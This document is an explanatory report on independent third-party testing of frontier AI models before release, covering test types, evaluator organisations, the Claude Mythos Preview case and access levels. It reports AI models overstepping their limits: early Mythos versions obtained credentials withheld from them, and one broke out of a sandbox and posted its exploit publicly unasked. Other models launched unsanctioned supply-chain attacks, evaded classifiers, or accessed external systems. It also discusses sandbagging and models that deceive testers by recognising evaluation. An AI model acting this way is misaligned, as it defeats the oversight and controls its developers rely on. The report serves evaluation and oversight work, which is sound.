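# Independent testing of frontier AI models before release: the case for a fast, permanent third-party capability

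## How frontier models are tested before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers train such models. The developer tests its own model for dangerous abilities and ordinarily decides when to release it. Since 2023, some developers have let outside organisations run their own tests before release or check the developer's tests. These third-party evaluators work by agreement with the developer. Supporters of a permanent testing body propose an independent organisation that keeps its staff, tests, computing and access agreements ready before any particular model arrives, and that can report before the developer decides on release.

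### From training to release

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that behaves as the developer wants. Much of this work is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well at tasks. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), which engineers can test while training continues. Engineers can also make a helpful-only version, with refusals and other safeguards reduced or removed, to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company evaluated several snapshots during training, then judged risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

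Developers look for different things at these points. Capability tests measure what a model can do, which for safety purposes mostly means what harm it could help someone do. Anthropic tests whether a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It also tests whether a model could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as able to give that help with known weapons, but concluded that it could not replace the specialists.

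A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model hold when a tester tries to get past them. These protections include the model's trained refusals and separate classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its work on safeguards that developers use their own staff for this testing, as well as outside "red teams" of skilled attackers and bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws.

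Behaviour tests examine what a model does unprompted when it has a task and some freedom in how to carry it out, such as whether it deceives people or oversteps its instructions. In September 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulations of this sort on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Capability tests instead measure whether a model is able to mount such an attack, so a developer can get reassuring results from one kind of test and alarming results from the other.

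Many of these tests need a harness, the software that gives a model tools such as a command line and lets it act as an agent over many steps. A poor harness can make a capable model look harmless. When the American evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the model and a setup guide for the harness of its coding agent, Codex (METR, 2026).

A developer's own employees use a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model acts as its makers intend) and monitors its behaviour closely. On public release, it adds protection against misuse at scale. Internal use produces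 evidence that no prepared test would. For example, Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs.

A model can also cause harm before it is released. An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and in August 2026 the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of this kind continues. METR had already argued in January 2025, in a post listed among its *Updates*, that models can be dangerous before public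 deployment, so testing at the point of release is not an adequate way to manage the risk. Anyone designing a body to test models before release therefore has to account for some hazards that arise well before the release date.

The rules for passing each gate come from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. The details vary considerably between developers, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the policies tend to share, including a timetable for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and conditions under which the company would halt development. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold,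 it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level under this procedure for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation brought stronger safeguards. By then, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework. Under the framework, no one outside the company has a vote on any of these decisions, and insiders weigh outside testers' findings only as evidence.

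When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card that reports the tests it ran and the risks it found. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together and follow a separate schedule. The system card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. Anthropic says in it that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and credits outside testers with specific parts, such as the British institute's work on cyberattack skills and alignment. Readers can see in detail what Anthropic says it found, but it is harder for them to judge from outside whether the tests were good enough and whether the conclusions follow from them.

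### What outside testers are for

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions that third-party work can serve: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. All three can apply both when a developer measures capabilities and when it tests safeguards.

Confirmation means examining the developer's own assessment. The outsider might re-run a test to see whether the result holds, review whether the test measures what the developer thinks it measures, or check the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe to release. In one of the Forum's examples, experts have named certain laboratory skills as the real obstacle to making a biological weapon, and a reviewer can check that the test questions probe those skills and are at the right difficulty.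 OpenAI sought confirmation in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. It had retrained the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big laboratories could repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method and changed its final procedure in response (OpenAI, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). In March 2026 METR reviewed a developer's whole argument. It examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's revised text, and published its opinion of both (METR, 2026).

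To check robustness, the outsider tests the same safety claim with a different method of its own choosing. For example, before the release of GPT-5, METR measured the model's "time horizon", an estimate of the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Outside red teams' attacks on safeguards are another example. Agreement between two different methods is stronger evidence than a repeat of one, because a repeated test has the same blind spots. However, outsiders' methods vary in quality and take time to build.

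Supplementation fills gaps in the developer's expertise or staffing. OpenAI invited biology experts to test their own scenarios, from start to finish, on a helpful-only version of GPT-5. The experts then scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This kind of work informs the developer's assessment but does not check it, so a company could commission a great deal of it and still be the only judge of its own claims. The case for an independent body rests on confirmation and robustness.

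The Forum represents developers, and its report leaves it to them to engage outside assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. This outside work complements internal processes rather than replacing them. The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that their results are difficult to compare without technical standards.

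### The testers, and how the practice grew

Much of the public record comes from a small group of organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests how far models can work autonomously, particularly on AI research, and it takes no payment for these evaluations. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer does not share. SecureBio works on biological risk, and its Virology Capabilities Test was among the outside evaluations of GPT-5.

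Two of the testers are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building up its evaluation team since November 2023 (UK AISI, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*). It is not a regulator, as the trade association techUK (2024) explained, and its tests do not certify models as safe. "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model," staff wrote in UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. CAISI's work with OpenAI has included looking for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf.

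Independent testing before release began with ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center that became the independent organization METR in December 2023. In March of that year, ARC Evals published an account of its evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In November 2023, at the summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments and leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

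METR's list of its model evaluations gives a rough measure of the change. The list has a gap of almost seventeen months after the entry for GPT-4 and Claude. Then, between August 2024 and November 2025, it has nine reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models, each produced in partnership with the developer. The list also has three reports that METR produced with no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR does such work only after release, because an evaluator without the developer's consent can't test a model until it is public.

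The pace picked up again in 2026, when METR published summaries of five pre-release evaluations between June and November. These evaluations varied widely in content. For Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of its abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented it with its own tests. The September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 addressed two claims: that the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and that AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR (2026) noted that this evaluation did not cover the model's alignment or its compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*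 (2026) says only, in one sentence, that external evaluators including METR tested the model before release.

Some testers have started to doubt the format. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside evaluators often worked on the final checkpoint shortly before launch, which is too late to catch problems that arise in training or internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which staff from Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company.

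### What "standing" and "fast" would add

Outside testing before release is therefore no longer rare, and METR's evaluations of Anthropic models look almost routine. Yet each engagement still depends on a willing developer and on whatever tests the evaluator has ready. Evaluators with a permanent capability would prepare in advance, and for several developers at once. For Mythos 5, for example, METR wrote that it would need more hard, production-ready tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities by testing alone. Nobody can build and debug a set of those in the couple of weeks that an evaluator typically has with a model. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can pool expertise on scheming and spread the cost across developers, but only if third-party assessment becomes the norm, since a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative company cannot support this.

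The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the date its findings are due. A fast evaluator reports its findings while the developer can still act on them by delaying the launch, limiting who gets the model or adding a safeguard. That speed depends on the evaluator being permanent, because one that has to negotiate a contract, adapt its harness and write new tasks after the model arrives will either miss the deadline or test less thoroughly.

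## The argument for a permanent testing body

The case for keeping a testing capability ready at all times rests on four premises:

1. People outside a developer cannot check its claims about a new model.
2. The developer has reasons to understate the model's dangers and reasons to advertise them, so its own word does not settle the matter.
3. An independent finding can help with the release decision only if it arrives before the decision.
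4. Preparing a good test takes longer than the time available once the model exists.

Conclusion: there should be a permanent capability for testing models before release, independent of the developers.

The argument leaves open whether one organisation or several should provide the testing, and whether a government should be in charge. It also rests on the premise that release decisions matter enough to justify the cost. Each premise is roughly right, but most need some rewording.

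### What outsiders can check

Some claims about a model depend on evidence that never leaves the company. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Anthropic also had to decide whether the model could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, a threshold in its safety framework. It concluded in the system card that the model could not, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

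The main reason was that staff had used Mythos Preview heavily in their own work, and the officer responsible for the framework judged that it was not close to replacing experienced researchers. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Measured on an internal capability index, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts split the trend line. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research. It admitted that this was the evidence it was least able to support in public, because the details were sensitive, but said it had shared more of the details with outside reviewers.

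Nobody could repeat that reasoning just by testing the model. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it has started giving a METR team the kind of access an employee has.

The premise is too sweeping for other claims. Once a model is on sale, anyone can measure how well it writes code or how easily users can get a dangerous recipe from it, but testing it before release requires the developer's permission. More accurately, outsiders cannot check any claim before release without the developer's cooperation, and testing the model will never be enough to check some claims. A body with access only to Mythos Preview could have measured the model's research skills, but it could not have checked Anthropic's explanation for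 the acceleration.

### Incentives in both directions

A developer has a reason to play down danger, because a bad test result can delay a release under its safety framework. A developer whose rival is about to launch will also be tempted to interpret borderline evidence in favor of release.

A developer also has reasons to exaggerate danger. Security teams will pay for a model that can break into computers, and a frightening announcement gets more attention than a table of benchmark scores. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a critic who suspected that Mythos Preview was being hyped. The critic complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model while telling everyone else "you can't evaluate it yourself".

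Neither incentive shows that a claim is false. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, which would be an expensive step to take just for publicity. The model's system card reached an alarming conclusion about hacking and a reassuring one about AI research. An honest company might well report that mixture about a model with uneven abilities, but so would a company that wanted both attention and freedom to continue its work, and readers have no good way to tell the two apart.

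Even honest developers make mistakes, so the case for outside testing doesn't depend on bad faith. Anthropic wrote that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. It also found a bug that had limited its tests to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text at once, even for models that could handle a million. The corrected scores did not change its conclusions, but an outside tester using different software would probably not have had the same bug.

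A testing body has to check alarming claims as carefully as reassuring ones. If companies and governments spend heavily defending against an exaggerated threat, they may well be slower to act on the next warning.

### Arriving before the decision

A finding can still be useful after release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on other people's machines. A finding can also inform later decisions. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into wide internal use on 24 February, gave a later version to selected organisations on 7 April and launched its successor, Mythos 5, in June. Evidence that came too late for the April release could still have informed the decision to launch Mythos 5.

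Developers make other decisions well before release. Before the internal launch in February, Anthropic reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours, the first time it had held such a review, and the model passed. The company later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it decided to launch the model internally. During testing, early versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. A tester told one version to break out of a sandbox, and it went on to post details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. An evaluator who first saw the model in March would have been too late to prevent any of this. According to Apollo Research, an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also happened long before the final checkpoint.

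Who receives the finding also matters. The developer needs it before release, but customers and governments may get it later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it leaves the public relying on the developer's word at launch. Even a finding that arrives in time may change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines the public evidence on how companies have responded.

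### Preparing a test

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what running a test involves. Staff first set up access to the model and work out how it behaves. They then choose a harness, try it on a small set of tasks, and launch about 1,000 runs on a larger set. The runs should take about a day, but software breaks and tasks need fixing. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

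That assumes the tasks already exist, and writing them is slower. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, to learn how long each one takes a person. AISI has been building hacking tests since 2023, starting with questions in chat, then self-contained puzzles, and finally simulated attacks on whole networks. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that this history let AISI compare Mythos Preview with earlier models like for like. Nobody could have assembled such a record in the spring of 2026.

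However, prepared tests go out of date. By May, AISI had only six puzzles that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could produce. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's internal index were also too easy for the model. A testing body therefore has to keep writing harder tasks, which is a good reason to make it permanent. Even then, it will sometimes receive a model whose abilities its tests cannot measure.

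### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic claimed that the model could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had used the model to identify thousands of unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

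Anthropic's researchers gave the details the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They had asked Mythos Preview and the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to attack known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. They also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

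These results came with some large qualifications. The Firefox tests left out the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser. In a version of the test with 250 attempts, almost every success relied on the same two bugs, although the model still beat its predecessors after the testers removed them. More than 99 per cent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. They instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents about the flaws. The hashes would let anyone later confirm that Anthropic had those documents in April, but not that the flaws were real. Human contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases,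 but Anthropic had hired the contractors.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published independent figures later in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, built around industrial systems. The simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

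METR had tested an early version during a limited window in March. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. AISI has calculated from METR's results that time horizons double about every 4.2 months. At that rate, the interval covers roughly eleven months of progress. The estimate also depends on modelling choices, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that most of the reasonable alternatives lower recent estimates of this kind.

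On 13 May, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The checkpoint completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. But according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using this checkpoint since 7 April. AISI's first figures therefore described a weaker model than the one in use, and AISI did not publish the right figures until five weeks after the launch.

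Informed people disagreed about how much of the alarm was justified. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, made a video about the model days after the announcement. He later answered his critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he put himself at "50/50".

The research group Epoch AI had also tested the model before release. On 11 June it tried to settle the argument from public evidence alone in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch found that sceptics had called the two models level because some of the published scores came from the early version of Mythos Preview,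 which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the models.

Epoch AI was less sure of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

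### What a standing body could have settled

A standing body could have cleared up some of this on launch day. If its access agreement had covered each major checkpoint, it could have published results for the early and launch versions side by side, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 would have been much less confusing. It could also have reported exploit writing and flaw finding separately from the start, which Epoch did nine weeks later.

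A permanent testing body could have given Mythos Preview and several older models the same code and the same budget, then counted the genuine flaws each one found. Epoch had to do without that experiment. Anthropic's comparison on 7,000 entry points comes close, but Anthropic ran it, and the grading mixes finding flaws with exploiting them. The body could also have examined a random sample of the unpatched flaws in confidence and reported how many were real, and the public would have learned far more from that than from the hashes.

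Anthropic would have had to agree to all of this. A permanent body has time to negotiate access in advance, but being permanent doesn't give it the power to require access.

Other uncertainties would have remained. AISI had been testing hacking skills for more than two years and still had no simulated network with active defenders, so a second body might well have lacked one too. The model's best possible performance was also unknown, because its results were still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The number of real attacks a general release would cause depends on who gets the model and how quickly software companies patch their products, and no test on a closed network can measure either. Someone would still have had to decide whether the benefit to defenders was worth the risk.

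### The alternatives

Trusting the developer would have worked fairly well in this case, because Anthropic's central claim, that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at writing exploits, held up. But nobody could be confident of this in April, and one company being right about one model is little evidence that a different company's next announcement will be right. Trust is least useful where claims depend on private judgement, such as those about the effect on AI research.

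Testing after release has advantages that supporters of a standing body tend to underrate. Thousands of people can take part, they test the actual product, and no contract limits what they publish. The curl result came from using the model on real code, and Epoch learned something from it about finding flaws that no benchmark had shown. But this approach would have failed for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never put it on general sale. It also fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them in response to what people find. In every other case, some of the harm may occur before anyone reports the problem.

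Hiring evaluators case by case is closest to current practice, and it lets a developer pick a specialist for each risk. But evaluators do not always have the capacity to cover every model. In the spring of 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that it had not measured, citing limited capacity. Time is also short. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was "severely time constrained" in one outside evaluation of its skill at AI research, so the results set only a lower bound on its ability.

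Since September, developers have moved towards embedding evaluators inside the company, which deals with much of the access problem and some of the timing problem. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask every frontier company to do this. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to take in several organisations, so that disagreements between them become visible. Their proposal is some way from a single permanent body, but an evaluator inside one company cannot easily tell whether that company's model is more dangerous than a competitor's. The Mythos Preview argument depended on that comparison, which requires common tests that somebody maintains between releases.

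### Objections and replies

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported widespread doubts about whether the science of testing is ready, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Models may also behave differently depending on who they think is testing them. The usual reply is that developers already release models on the strength of the same immature science, so excluding outside testers does not make the decision any better founded. This is fair, but the objection is much stronger against some tests than others. A model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, even if the benchmark is flawed, but the tester learns much less when a model fails or behaves well.

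For the same reason, a pass may give false assurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. A testing body can reduce this danger by refusing to issue passes, as AISI already does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. An evaluator can then report that a claim failed, or that it could not tell whether the claim was true. The testing body has less control over what the developer does with the result. Anthropic, for instance, mentioned METR's testing in its announcement of Opus 5.5 but none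 of the testing's limits.

Delaying a model's release also delays fixes for the security flaws it could help find. The security company Palo Alto Networks told Anthropic's programme that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. Defenders have little time to fix such flaws. UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, so a month of testing would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead.

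Supporters reply that testing need not add a month. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and METR's process takes one or two weeks if the tasks are ready. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends including outside assessors in the American government's testing scheme. It acknowledges that they would add time but describes the delay as manageable, because the research centres it proposes using already have the contracts, staff and secure facilities. Preparation shortens the delay, though how much depends on the release schedule. Giving the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did, also makes waiting less harmful.

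A shortage of qualified people is a more awkward problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. A new body would have to recruit from the same small pool as AISI, METR and the developers. If it took its staff from AISI and METR, there might be no more testing than before.

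Governments already do some of this testing. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking ability. Participating developers give the government access up to 30 days before a model goes to its first trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider is in a position to catch errors. Because the results are classified, they also could not settle a public dispute like the one over Mythos Preview.

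That criticism does not apply to AISI, which publishes its results, has no stake in the developers and keeps its tests ready between models. At least for hacking, it already has most of the features proposed for a permanent testing body, except a guaranteed right of access. This weakens the case for founding a new organisation, since a government could expand AISI or copy it instead.

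## What testers are allowed to see and use

Even with its staff and tests ready, an evaluator depends on the access the developer gives it. Some evaluators could only query the finished model, and only for a few days. Others could also read internal documents, interview the developer's staff and test versions of the model without safeguards. Sharing more lets outsiders check more of the developer's claims, but it also creates security risks and takes up employees' time.

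*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant testers: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Each level includes everything in the one before.

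| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and replies, including from training checkpoints and a helpful-only version; the model's written reasoning; a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; control over how the model picks its words; the probability of each word; the filters' responses | Full view of the model's internal calculations; fine-tuning towards any objective; direct access to the filters |
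| Information | The standing instructions and tools the model has; an outline of its training data; brief statements about internal tests; the safeguards and how well they perform | Detailed methods of the internal tests; non-public settings | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

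A developer need not grant the same level of access in every row, but the rows depend on each other. A tester who gets full internal reports but only one week to read them will learn little from them. Extra documents also can't replace examining the model's internals, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from its replies alone.

### AL1: questioning the model

At AL1 the tester has black-box access, meaning it can send prompts and read the replies. That is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous.

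Showing that a model can't do something is much harder than showing that it can. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and a better prompt might have worked. If a tester asks the same question 1,000 times and never gets a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a product with millions of users would give many dangerous answers. The test also covers only one wording of the question.

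A tester who gets a refusal learns nothing about what the model knows. A helpful-only version removes most of this uncertainty, but the tester also needs the ordinary version to see how well the released product is protected. If the tester can also turn the safety filters on and off, they can find out how much of the protection comes from the filters and how much from the model's own training.

Testers at this level also benefit greatly from seeing the model's reasoning. Most frontier models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The raw text can help a tester tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, declined, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading such text, according to *Evaluation Awareness*,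 a report by the policy institute IAPS. The report warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people can't read, and testers would then lose this evidence at every access level.

Even with all this, black-box testing has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Charnock and colleagues call the assurance from AL1 basic, and think the level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. It is also the cheapest for the developer, since the model stays on the company's own computers. The main security worry is the helpful-only version, which a malicious evaluator, or someone with an evaluator's stolen password, could use to plan a real attack.

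### AL2: probabilities and retraining

AL2 gives the tester grey-box access, a partial view of the model's workings and some ability to change them. This includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. On a multiple-choice question about handling a virus, a black-box tester sees only the option the model picked, and would have to repeat the question dozens of times to estimate how likely it was to pick the correct one. A tester with log-probabilities might see from a single query that the chance was 40 per cent. Needing fewer queries can partly make up for a short testing window.

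Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the tester chooses, matters more. A criminal group may be willing to spend weeks getting a dangerous ability out of a model, and a tester with a few days of prompting will probably underestimate what the group could achieve. Fine-tuning on relevant examples gives the tester a better estimate of the limit of what the model can do. This is most useful for models that customers will be able to retrain, including any whose weights the developer publishes. The tester still has to interpret the result carefully, because too much training may teach the model the ability being measured, and poor training will still miss abilities.

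Evaluators have long wanted this kind of access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post about METR's early work, quotes a statement on the testing of GPT-4 in 2023. According to that statement, METR's predecessor would need the final version of the model and the ability to do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

The developer exposes more at this level. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from log-probabilities, and a tester's notes on how to defeat the safety filters would be valuable to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues still think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. Developers have already offered most of the access AL2 requires to at least one outside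 party. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details such as the filters' scores and known weaknesses. The exception is training data, about which no frontier company appeared, as of January 2026, to have told evaluators more than AL1 requires.

### AL3: looking inside

White-box access lets testers see a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. Testers can use activations to train a probe, a simple detector for internal patterns associated with behavior such as lying. They can also change the activations directly to see whether the model shows an ability that no prompt had revealed.

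The strongest reason to give testers access to more than a model's replies is evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model that can deceive and recognises that it is being tested could appear harmless in every test and behave differently after release. A tester who sees only the replies has no good way to rule this out. The model's written reasoning may reveal the deception, but only if the model writes down what it is doing.

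White-box tests have their own errors. A probe that seems to detect lying may instead be detecting something that often accompanied lying in its training examples. Most of the evidence that these methods find hidden behaviour comes from open-weight models. When Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with AL3 access.

AL3 places the greatest burden on developers. Someone with access to activations and gradients has a better chance of reconstructing parts of the model, possibly including its weights. Testing also takes longer, and company engineers have to explain their systems to the testers. The paper therefore suggests AL3 for large jumps in ability where the release decision depends on the evaluation, or where privacy-preserving tools make this access safe.

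### What staff can tell a tester

The tester needs documents and answers from staff as well as access to the model, because even the deepest access does not show how the company tested the model or what happened when employees used it.

The easiest evidence for a developer to provide is a written attestation, but it gives the tester almost nothing to check. OpenAI, for example, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. A description of the company's test methods is better, since the tester can look for flaws in it. Full transcripts are better still, because they can show whether a model scored badly because it lacked ability or because somebody ran the test poorly. They may also contain hazardous details, such as information about particular pathogens, so a developer has good reason to limit who reads them.

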